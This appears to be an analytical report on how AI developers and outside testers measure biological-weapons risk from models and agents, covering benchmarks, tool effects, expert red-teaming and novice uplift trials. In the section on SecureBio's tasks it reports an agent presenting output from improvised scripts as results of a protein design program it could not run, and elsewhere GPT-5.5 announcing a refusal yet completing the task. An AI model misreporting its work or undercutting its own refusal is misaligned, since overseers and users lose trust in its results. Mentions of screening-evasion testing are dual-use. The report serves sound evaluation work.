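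### Why a score is a minimum, and less precise than it looks

OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound on a model's capability because the model may score higher with a better prompt, further training, more time or a better scaffold. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of capability than a low score is of its absence.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing instructions for a laboratory robot. OpenAI's o4-mini made mistakes in simulation, partly because it did not always check its work with the simulator it had been given. The researchers then tested the same model with a real robot and a harmless DNA assembly. This time a person made sure the model saw its errors by pasting the error message back whenever a script failed to run. The model usually fixed the fault at the first attempt, and all three experiments succeeded.

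Tests can underestimate capability if they use the wrong version of a model. Developers use helpful-only models to find the maximum capability, but on one long virology task Anthropic found that its final, safety-trained models scored higher.

A contaminated score can't be treated as a lower bound on a model's ability, because contamination makes the model look more capable than it is. When an agent has a browser, leaked answers can inflate its score while a poor scaffold hides some of its ability, and there is then no simple way to tell whether the result is too high or too low.

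The error bars around OpenAI's scores can also be too narrow. To calculate them, the company repeatedly resampled the model's attempts at each question while keeping the questions fixed. This captures the model's inconsistency but ignores the luck in choosing the questions. Suppose a test has ten questions, and the model always gets the same eight right. Resampling its attempts gives 80% every time, so the error bar has no width, even though ten different questions on the same subject might have given 60%.

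The ProtocolQA set has 108 questions. A rough calculation suggests that the choice of questions alone could move a score of 28% by up to about eight points either way. Some of this uncertainty cancels out when a developer tests one model on the same questions with and without browsing. It matters more for claims about the wider skill the questions represent, such as whether a model is as good as a PhD scientist at fixing protocols.

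### Claude Opus 4 and its siblings

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 alongside Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, mostly with search tools or biology software:

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in |
| Long virology task 2 | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 | Same |
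| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | 18 | 17 | 17 | 27 |
| Creative biology | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 | None |

Anthropic developed the two long virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and the consultancy Signature Science. They require an agent to complete a complex process from start to finish, including designing the workflow and writing the laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored well above the other models and passed Anthropic's "rule-in" mark on one task. Anthropic said only that these results increased its concern. It was probably right not to treat one automated score as proof, but the result shows that Opus 4 was far from clearly low-risk.

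Both virology scores allow the model five attempts, which may overstate its ability. On the creative biology test, whose questions concern unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it would have scored 0.81 if only its best answer to each question from 30 attempts had counted. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. A novice choosing among five virology plans would have much the same problem.

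The weapons knowledge score is the number of questions on which the model did better than human experts. Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than the older Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic considered the result unreliable because people marked the answers by hand. On SecureBio's virology questions, Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than Sonnet 3.7. All three had passed the expert average of 22.1%, so the test could no longer rule anything out. That average is much lower than the 40% on OpenAI's virology test because Anthropic used a format that requires selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

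None of the models fully passed a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening. They could produce designs that would assemble correctly or designs that escaped screening, but no design did both. On four of the six computational biology tasks, all three models scored clearly below the level that would have worried Anthropic.

The largest gains were on long tasks that required tools, while scores on knowledge questions barely changed. This supports Anthropic's view that Opus 4 had become better at using tools. But Opus 4 also scored highest of the three models on three of the four sections of LAB-Bench, a public test of practical biology that Anthropic ran without search or biology software, and it matched or beat the human baseline on those three. Some of the improvement was therefore in the model's own knowledge or reasoning. To separate that from better tool use, Anthropic would have needed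 to run the virology tasks without tools as well, and it published no such comparison.

### Tests that change the tools

Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) made the closest independent comparison in *LABBench2*, a successor to LAB-Bench with more than 1,900 tasks. They tested leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, first without tools and then with the tools each model offered, mainly web search and code execution.

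Tools helped a great deal when the answer was in a particular research paper, patent or clinical trial. They also substantially improved work with DNA sequences, where a model has to handle thousands of letters without an error. This improvement probably came from code execution, which narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker models. A developer that tests models only without tools could therefore underestimate the weaker ones most.

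Tools helped much less on tasks that required more than finding the right document. Models could read a scientific figure well when given the image, but did worse when they had to locate it in a full paper, and worse still when they also had to find the paper. Extracting records from specialised databases remained among the hardest tasks even with tools.

These results help explain the small browsing gains OpenAI reported for deep research. OpenAI's questions mostly tested what a model knew or could work out, while the largest gains in LABBench2 came from finding specific documents and doing exact calculations. A gain of one to four points on troubleshooting questions is therefore weak evidence that a browser adds little for a novice, who may mainly need help gathering scattered sources. But the LABBench2 tasks are benign, and finding a clinical trial is very different from carrying out an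 experiment. Laurent and colleagues have also put their tasks online, so future agents with browsers may find them.

Scaffolds, like individual tools, can affect scores. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a biomedical scaffold called Biomni added 6 to 12 points to the bare model's score on text questions. They also cite a test of biomedical data analysis in which changing the scaffold affected scores more than moving to a new generation of model did.

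Their own results were less favourable to specialised software. They tested general and biology-specific agents with several language models, running every combination three times on each task. The agents handled routine two-dimensional images well, but on some tasks that involved a third dimension or a sequence over time, none scored above 0.19 out of 1. Biological scaffolds, stronger models and detailed expert instructions did not close this gap. Scores also varied more between repeated runs of one agent than between different agents, so a developer that runs each configuration once could easily mistake luck for the effect of a new tool.

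Many published rankings can't show how much tools contribute because they change the model and the scaffold together. In *Speak to a Protein* (2025), five agent systems scored between 61.3% and 88.7% on 50 data-analysis tasks from the BixBench benchmark. The systems ran on different language models, so the 27-point spread doesn't measure what the tools contributed. The leader, a version of Biomni, had tools chosen for that kind of work, which may well explain much of its lead. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) gives its own agent 82.4% on BixBench, 7.3 points ahead of the next system, but this comparison also mixes the effects of the model and the scaffold. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) gives each pair of model and scaffold its own score, which at least makes the combination explicit. It also counts separately the tasks that a pair passes once, most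 of the time and every time.

### Scores since 2025

The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's current flagship model scores nearly three times the expert average on SecureBio's virology test. Epoch AI reports in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that models have rapidly approached full marks on most public multiple-choice tests in this area. It argues that a poor score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a good score is ambiguous. Since current models nearly always score well, developers now learn much less from these tests than they did when models were weak.

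Agentic tests are harder to pass from memory alone. Liu and colleagues gave eight models the same scaffold and compared them with experts who had a PhD in biology, or similar experience, and at least two years of programming. The experts could spend up to five hours on each task. They averaged 0.33 on designing DNA fragments, compared with 0.70 to 1.00 for the models. On programming the laboratory robot, they averaged 0.20, compared with 0.51 to 1.00 for the models. The experts averaged 0.22 on evading DNA screening. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on that task, at 0.78, but the scoring gave partial credit, so this doesn't mean it usually produced a complete working design.

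The comparison probably exaggerates the models' advantage, because the experts had to write code for work they would normally do with ready-made design software. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the screening task, so their scores on it don't measure their ability. Because every model had the same tools, the results can't show how much the tools contributed.

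Agents still often fail at longer tasks. In *BixBench3* (2026), they had to reproduce the analysis of published biology studies from raw data, averaging 67 gigabytes per task. The best of 13 models reproduced 48% of the requested results. Pan and colleagues note that the weakest attempts tended to stop early, repeat the same failed step or submit placeholder files. Better scaffolds might prevent some of these failures, so the score could rise without any change to the model.

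## What outside biosecurity experts found when they used the agents

Automated tests cover only the questions their designers thought to include. OpenAI also had outside specialists use ChatGPT agent and report what they noticed. Specialists from SecureBio and Signature Science took part, as did seven others whom OpenAI invited. Anthropic had outside testers do similar work on Claude Opus 4.

### Questions that reward a search

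Eight members of SecureBio's AI team used a helpful-only version of the agent through ChatGPT. Because they entered questions by hand, they chose a small number instead of running whole benchmarks, to check whether the agent could answer questions that o3 could not. They used "hard" questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and "control" questions, which o3 reliably got right. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly.

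On the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent answered the 10 control questions and failed the 15 hard ones, much as o3 did. The test largely covers practical know-how for virology laboratories, and some questions include images, so a web search may not help much.

The agent did better on World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. In a later report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio (2026) describes the full test as 96 questions with written answers, which are marked against lists of points that each answer must and must not include. For ChatGPT agent, SecureBio picked ten questions that depend mainly on a thorough literature search, for instance because the answer appears in a single publication. The agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

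Together, the two results suggest that the browser helped when there was relevant information to find and did little otherwise. SecureBio reached the same view from its whole assessment, and added that the browser gave the agent some new capabilities that an attacker would value.

The evidence is thin, though. An agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each of the ten questions, would get four or more right about one time in 20. Some of o3's earlier failures were probably bad luck, so an equally able model would tend to do slightly better on questions chosen because of those failures. SecureBio also chose the ten questions to reward searching, so the results can show that a search sometimes helps, but not how often it would help someone with a real project.

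Two virologists on SecureBio's staff, with six and ten years of laboratory work on dangerous human viruses, also spent about ten hours in open-ended conversations with the agent. They found its citations and links more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It also handled single requests that combined background, experimental design and practical help better than earlier models had. Both improvements would save a novice a good deal of work, but they would not show up in a test that marks one short answer at a time.

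### Three tasks and an invented result

OpenAI also reported how the agent did on three of SecureBio's computer-based tasks. In Fragment Design, where the agent writes code to design pieces of DNA, it got a perfect score in nearly every run. Pathogen Acquisition tests whether an agent could help someone get around an established control on access to a pathogen. The agent partly succeeded, and it avoided a mistake that had often made earlier models fail.

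The third task, Biodesign Tool Use, called for a specialised program that generates protein sequences. The agent could not install or run the program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real one. o3 had done the same after similar failures.

A person can catch this by reading the record of the run, but grading software that checks only whether the submitted sequences are in the right format might give the agent credit. An experienced user might also become suspicious, while a novice would probably carry on with the false results. The failure therefore makes the agent less useful to a novice attacker, but it would be unwise to rely on it as a safeguard, because OpenAI could accidentally remove it with an update that lets the program install.

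### The change during testing

SecureBio had also planned to use two of its unpublished tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers detailed, practical knowledge for work on high-risk human pathogens, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers general laboratory methods. The testers selected five hard questions and five control questions from each.

The product appeared to change during this part of the assessment. The agent normally searched the web, reasoned and ran code in a long chain of actions, but it began to answer after a single reasoning step, which usually lasted about 15 seconds. Its performance dropped, and it scored lower than o3 on the selected questions. OpenAI reported the change in the system card but did not explain it.

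The testers were still using ChatGPT agent, but it had stopped working as an agent and seems to have made little or no use of its tools. These scores therefore don't show whether the full agent was better or worse than o3.

This was unlucky because the pathogen test was closer than SecureBio's other question sets to the danger that worried OpenAI. The two spoiled tests made up 20 of the 55 questions SecureBio asked the agent by hand, and OpenAI did not report repeating them with the agent working normally.

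The change was at least obvious. If the search tool had instead begun to return fewer pages, or OpenAI had cut the reasoning budget by a quarter, the agent would have scored a little lower, and the testers might well have attributed the difference to the model.

Any product that runs on a developer's servers carries this risk, since the developer can change it at any time, sometimes by accident. Testers can ask for a frozen version, save a record of every tool call, and repeat a few control questions at the start and end of each session. If the agent fails a question on Tuesday that it always got right on Monday, the configuration has probably changed, and the testers should find out how before they trust any new score.

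At SecureBio the agent took fewer steps and did worse. After launch, an update could have the opposite, more worrying effect. If it made the agent take more steps, or recover better when a program fails to install, it could raise the agent's capability without a new model or an announcement.

By 2026 SecureBio was testing checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. It had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for a week in April and ran its knowledge tests on the newer one at least ten times. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the results for one checkpoint meant to represent the launch version. A checkpoint keeps the weights fixed, but testers still have to keep the tools the same.

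### Search on for Astra, off for the others

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) at first reported a score of 61.6% for the model on World-Class Biology, compared with 67.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures exclude questions the models refused. On 30 October, according to the news site Infobae (2026), OpenAI corrected Astra's score to 59.2%. Astra had been tested with web search on, while the comparison models had been tested with it off.

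Astra trailed the other model before and after the correction, which widened the gap from 6 points to 8.4. If the two had been a point or two apart, the mistake could have put the wrong model ahead.

If the new figure comes from a run without search, as the explanation implies, the correction also shows that search added 2.4 points to the model's score on an expert-level biology test, or a little over two correct answers in 96. Developers rarely publish the effect of a single tool on a model's score in such a test.

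That result is compatible with ChatGPT agent's four correct answers against o3's 1.5, though it sounds much smaller. The agent led by two and a half answers on ten questions that SecureBio picked because searching helps to answer them. If it had gained nothing on the other 86 questions, its lead on the whole test would have been 2.6 percentage points. The models are different and more than a year apart, so the close match is partly a coincidence. Still, the benefit of search looks large on the ten selected questions and is easy to miss in the overall score.

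The Astra mistake is also relevant to the July 2025 comparison. If o3 answered its questions without search, the difference between 4 and 1.5 reflects both the browser and a newer model.

Other settings can also change these scores. SecureBio gave its newer GPT-5.5 checkpoint 53.2% on World-Class Biology. Its later report put GPT-5.6 Sol at 68%, about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. The model version or the way SecureBio ran it must have differed, and this changed the score more than the search tool did in Astra's case. The scaffold is not an obvious explanation, since Sol scored about 68% both with and without Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents.

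A task-based test has a similar discrepancy. ReproBAIT measures how well an agent can rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. SecureBio reported that Sol recovered an average of 82% of the original tools' performance. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports 69% for Sol and 83% for Astra on the same six tasks, which may not be the tasks behind SecureBio's average. Comparing SecureBio's score for Sol with OpenAI's score for Astra would suggest almost no change, but the two scores in the Astra card show a 14-point gain.

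### OpenAI's invited experts

OpenAI invited seven experts with professional and academic backgrounds relevant to biosafety and biosecurity. Each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent and then filled in a survey. They scored how well the agent completed their tasks and how much it might help users at different levels, and compared it with other models and resources they knew.

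Seven experts rated the agent's success on the tasks they attempted, giving it an average of about 7.7 out of 10. OpenAI calls this a success rate, but it doesn't mean that the agent completed 77% of the tasks.

The experts rated the agent about level with a specialist on work that did not need tools, such as finding information about a protocol or explaining why an experiment had failed. It did worse on agentic tasks, such as using biological design software and downloading genomes. OpenAI suggested that reliability problems might be responsible, since some responses were incomplete and the product had technical glitches.

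The agent was therefore weakest at agentic tasks. This is less reassuring than it looks, because if glitches were to blame, ordinary software maintenance might be enough to improve the results. If the model had instead lacked the biological knowledge for these tasks, OpenAI would probably have needed to train a better one first.

The experts thought the agent could give substantial uplift, particularly to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. It might reduce days of research to minutes. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and the judgement to use the answers well. The agent also gave wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts saw a resourceful, persistent novice as the real threat.

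The experts' findings do not settle whether the agent met OpenAI's definition of High capability. The undergraduate counts as a novice under that definition, but the experts thought they would still struggle. The graduate student who would benefit most is arguably no longer a novice. The persistent novice is harder to judge. The experts thought such a person might succeed despite the agent's mistakes, but no one can observe that kind of persistence in a session of a few hours.

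The experts may also have understated the agent's uplift by OpenAI's measure. OpenAI's baseline is from 2021, but the experts compared the agent with the models and resources they knew, which presumably included recent chatbots.

### Signature Science and novel threats

Signature Science's biosecurity and chemistry experts tested whether the model, before OpenAI added its safeguards, could help create a novel biological threat, a danger closer to OpenAI's Critical level. They wrote scenarios, judged the exchanges against OpenAI's risk thresholds, and rated none of them Critical. The model was effective at bringing together published work on modified and novel threats, but the experts found no significant uplift, beyond existing resources, in designing a threat that would be new, feasible and dangerous.

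Skill at combining sources helps less with a novel design than with a known threat, because the crucial part of a novel design is not yet in the literature.

The finding is reasonable evidence against a Critical rating, and the experts behind it are better placed than most people to recognise a workable design. OpenAI did not report how many experts took part, how many scenarios they wrote or how long they spent, so it is hard to tell how thorough the search was.

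### The testers who found Claude Opus 4 different

Anthropic said it activated ASL-3 partly because some outside testers judged that Claude Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested".

The remark is difficult to weigh because it refers only to "some" testers, and we don't know how many saw nothing unusual. The testers were also comparing Opus 4 with earlier models, not with the CBRN-3 threshold, and a model can differ from its predecessors and still fall short of the threshold. But people who test successive models learn what an ordinary improvement looks like, so their surprise is useful when automated results are as mixed as they were for Opus 4.

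Later results give the testers a little support. In SecureBio's April 2026 comparison, almost a year after the launch, Opus 4 still scored higher than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint on the pathogen and molecular biology tests, counting only the questions Opus 4 answered. But it refused more than 90% of the pathogen questions and over half of the molecular biology ones, and the ones it answered may have been easier than the rest.

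### Whether experts can judge what a novice could do

Experts are most useful when they check whether a good score means what it seems to mean. The helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra produced a response that earned full marks on both criteria of a test called Advanced Screening Evasion, the first SecureBio had seen do so. SecureBio's experts then read the response and found possible problems with its efficiency and reliability, so SecureBio was uncertain whether the approach would work in practice.

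Reading transcripts can also reveal help that software checking only for refusals would miss. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal and then kept using its tools, in some runs until it completed the task.

Working scientists can test a model against unpublished research, which a public benchmark can't include. Three SecureBio researchers, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours using GPT-5.5. In one exchange, they gave the model a set of samples and a research aim and asked it to plan the experiments. Its plan largely matched a follow-up study that was still unpublished, so the model could not have looked it up. But GPT-5.5 refused so many questions in two of the researchers' specialities that they struggled to find the limits of its knowledge there.

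It is hard for an expert to predict what a novice could do with an agent. A virologist knows which question to ask next, fills in missing steps without noticing and quickly spots wrong answers. A session may therefore go well largely because of the virologist's own knowledge, leading the virologist to overestimate how far a beginner would get. Experts may also underestimate the agent's help to a beginner by dismissing an explanation as basic when the beginner would have needed it.

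Experts' reports are more reliable when they describe help the experts received themselves. SecureBio's biologists were describing their own experience when they reported that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, although a person still had to make up for its limited judgement. OpenAI's seven experts were rating help they had not experienced themselves when they assessed how much ChatGPT agent would help an undergraduate.

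SecureBio acknowledges a similar gap in its benchmarks. In *2025 in Review*, its directors, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), describe the link between scores and real-world risk as an open question, and they made it a focus of the organisation's work for 2026.

The testers' independence matters too, because the findings rely heavily on their judgement. OpenAI chose its seven experts and summarised their views itself. SecureBio earns money by licensing its tests to AI developers, including some whose models it assesses. It has some protection against pressure because it follows published principles for independent assessment and kept control of its methods when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It also now publishes its own reports, so readers no longer have to rely on the developer's summary.

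OpenAI did not expect expert opinion to settle what novices could do with an AI. A month before launching ChatGPT agent, it said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it was investing in laboratory studies in which novices would attempt harmless tasks resembling the dangerous ones. Such a study can check the experts' prediction directly by recording whether beginners with an AI get stuck at the bench where the experts thought they would.

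## Controlled studies of novices with and without AI

OpenAI published one controlled study of novices using ChatGPT agent. People without biology training took two 60-minute written quizzes about two known threats, anthrax and the plant toxin abrin, and did no laboratory work. They took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources but no AI, and a second with the agent.

OpenAI first tried the method on experienced red-teamers (people who test AI systems by attacking them) with no background in biosafety. It then had a vendor recruit contractors trained in other scientific and technical fields. Everyone had at least a day to get used to the agent. Each quiz asked for 10 to 15 long answers, and graders gave partial credit based on how specific and complete each answer was.

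| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

### What the quiz scores can rule out

To judge whether 5.8 points is a lot, we need to know how much individual scores vary. Cohen's d is a common measure of effect size that divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. OpenAI did not publish the standard deviations, but they can be recovered from the ± figures, which are 95% confidence intervals. Such an interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, and a standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. So:

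standard deviation = half-width of the interval × √n ÷ 1.96

For the abrin quiz, this gives standard deviations of 4.3 × √38 ÷ 1.96 = 13.5 points without the agent and 7.9 × √48 ÷ 1.96 = 27.9 points with it. Pooled by group size, they give 22.7, so d is 5.8 ÷ 22.7, or about 0.26. For anthrax, the standard deviations are 26.2 and 28.4, the pooled figure is 27.1, and d is about −0.03.

OpenAI tested whether the effect size d was greater than 0.6, which it called a large effect. On the abrin quiz, that would be a gain of about 14 points. The test gave p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. These are the probabilities of a result at least as high as the observed one if the true effect were exactly 0.6, so the chance of a result as low as OpenAI's would be about 5% for abrin and 1% for anthrax.

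OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect. The results support this conclusion, but only barely for abrin. A non-significant test would not have been enough on its own, because a p-value of 0.5 is also non-significant and would have meant that the observed effect was about 0.6.

A moderate effect is still possible. By the same approximation, the 95% range for d runs from about −0.17 to 0.68 for abrin and from −0.48 to 0.41 for anthrax. Both ranges include a true effect of 0.4, which would equal nine points on the abrin quiz.

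OpenAI chose the study's size to detect a large effect. With groups of this size, an ordinary test for a difference in either direction has a statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect, of about 80% for an effect of 0.6 but only a little over 25% for an effect of 0.3. OpenAI would have needed about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3.

This calculation treats the groups as independent. Within each quiz they probably were, since the numbers suggest that 48 people took the anthrax quiz without the agent and the abrin quiz with it, while the others did the reverse. But the two quizzes' results aren't independent of each other, because the same people took both. If the 48 were better at such quizzes, they would have raised the scores with the agent on abrin and without it on anthrax, which is the pattern OpenAI found. Averaging the two differences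 removes much of that distortion and leaves a gain of about 2.5 points. It can't remove any effect of practice or tiredness if everyone used the agent second.

Scores on the abrin quiz were about twice as spread out with the agent as without it, so the average may also hide large gains for some people and lost time for others. That would matter for biological risk, where a few very successful users are a bigger worry than a small average gain. But scores on the anthrax quiz were widely spread in both groups, so the narrow spread in the abrin group without the agent could be due to chance.

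#### Safeguards on, and one hour to work

Participants used a version of the product from shortly before launch, with its safeguards on. The study therefore measured how much help a novice could get from the safeguarded product, whereas OpenAI's High threshold concerns the model's capabilities. If a participant gained nothing, the agent may have been unable to answer, or it may have refused. A third group using a helpful-only version would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

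OpenAI treated the study as a safeguard test, citing the result as evidence that novices could not piece together dangerous knowledge from many small requests. That use is reasonable, but the study shouldn't count as evidence that the High designation was unnecessary.

The time limit also put the agent at a disadvantage. An hour for 10 to 15 answers leaves four to six minutes each, which is very little for a product designed to search many sources and work through long tasks.

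### Two days to write a plan

Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its own trial, so the result is more informative about capability. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, with the Research feature and extended thinking, which lets the model reason for longer. Deloitte graded the plans.

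The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divided each AI group's score by the control group's and reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Anthropic judged the Opus 4 figure too close to the 2.8 limit.

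With groups this small, that caution was justified. Anthropic reported the control and Opus 4 scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% without saying what the ± meant. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6, a range that includes 2.8. If they are 95% intervals, the range widens to about 1.4 to 4.4.

The higher limit was impossible to reach, because five times the control group's 25% is 125% and a perfect plan scores only 100%. Anthropic had also set an alternative limit, a raw uplift of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points, it was impossible to reach too, since the largest possible gap was 75 points. Because the control group scored so well, the trial could clear a model or be inconclusive, but it could not show that a model was dangerous.

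Every participant made at least one critical error, and a plan with many good parts can still fail because of one bad one, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that a plan had a 63% chance of working. Anthropic accepted that written trials are much weaker stand-ins for real attacks, which also depend on materials, persistence and practical skill, but kept a strict limit as a precaution.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have reported a human uplift trial. The list is from July 2025 and does not include OpenAI's quiz study, which came out that month.

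### Large gains on computer-based tasks

Novices gained much more from AI in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The study used eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on long coding tasks, usually one each.

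The AI users could choose among several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. They could also send one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. The control group could search the web but not use AI.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was between three and four times as high with AI. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts using only the internet scored 31.0%.

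The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI help. On LAB-Bench, for example, AI-assisted novices scored 42.2% and the best model by itself scored 60.5%. Novices may have asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. An agent that carries out a whole task might close some of this gap because it leaves fewer decisions to the user, though the study did not test that.

AI did not help on one set of tasks, long virology problems, where the control group scored 58.2% and the AI users 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having AI. If they are right, much of the uplift on such tasks comes from finding the right source, which is where a search tool should help most. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is weak evidence.

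OpenAI's quiz takers gained little from ChatGPT agent with its monitors on, while nearly 90% of the AI users in this study gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. The monitors may not explain the difference, because the models, questions and time limits also differed. Some users who gave no sign of trouble may also have received incomplete answers without realising it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

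The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI. Earlier laboratory trials had involved ten people or fewer.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 and had 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the full process. Staff taught safety but gave no technical guidance, and participants had to work out for themselves which supplies they needed. The people who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

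The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The models included Claude Opus 4 and o3, and later GPT-5. ChatGPT agent is not on the published list of models, although OpenAI launched it three weeks into the trial.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

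#### A trial planned for more successes

Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and chose a sample size that would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks were much harder than expected, and the control group's success rate was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

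The researchers had not simply been careless. Subject experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated both rates, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it.

The other measures were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

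The researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the most useful number in the study because it makes a very large effect unlikely but leaves room for a moderate one. It is less secure than the main result because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results.

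#### Wrong answers at the bench

AI helped most clearly with cell culture, a task that depended heavily on practical skill. This suggests that AI can help teach such skill, though there is also some evidence against that. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique or a healthy dish of cells looks like. The AI users had more trouble with molecular cloning, where the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies.

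In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a US research institute, later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding novices back. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If bad advice caused many of the failures, the 2025 trial probably underestimates how much current models could help a beginner.

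Tools might have prevented some of these errors too, since models in the LABBench2 tests handled DNA sequences much better once they had tools. An agent that checked its sequences with code might have given better advice on cloning. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their estimate to models with additional scaffolding and tools.

Better tools would not remove every obstacle, because beginners would still need to know when to use them. Four in ten of the AI users never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and those who used AI more were not significantly more successful in cell culture.

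### Precaution before the evidence

The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The trials mostly fit that view, although the digital and laboratory tasks also differed in difficulty and length. OpenAI's quiz is an exception, perhaps because of the safeguards and the time limit.

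For a decision about biological risk, the laboratory result probably matters more than the test scores, because making a weapon eventually requires laboratory work. The result gives some support to the view that the 2025 designations came too early, since very few participants completed the core tasks even though the AI group could use Claude Opus 4 without its classifiers. But participants moved freely between models, so the study did not test Opus 4 specifically, and it can't rule out that AI access doubles the success rate.

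Whether a doubling would be dangerous depends on how many people try, how far they get now and how much harm a success would cause. Forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The top of Hong and colleagues' range for a typical task is well below fivefold. This is reassuring about chatbots in mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence about the agents that followed.

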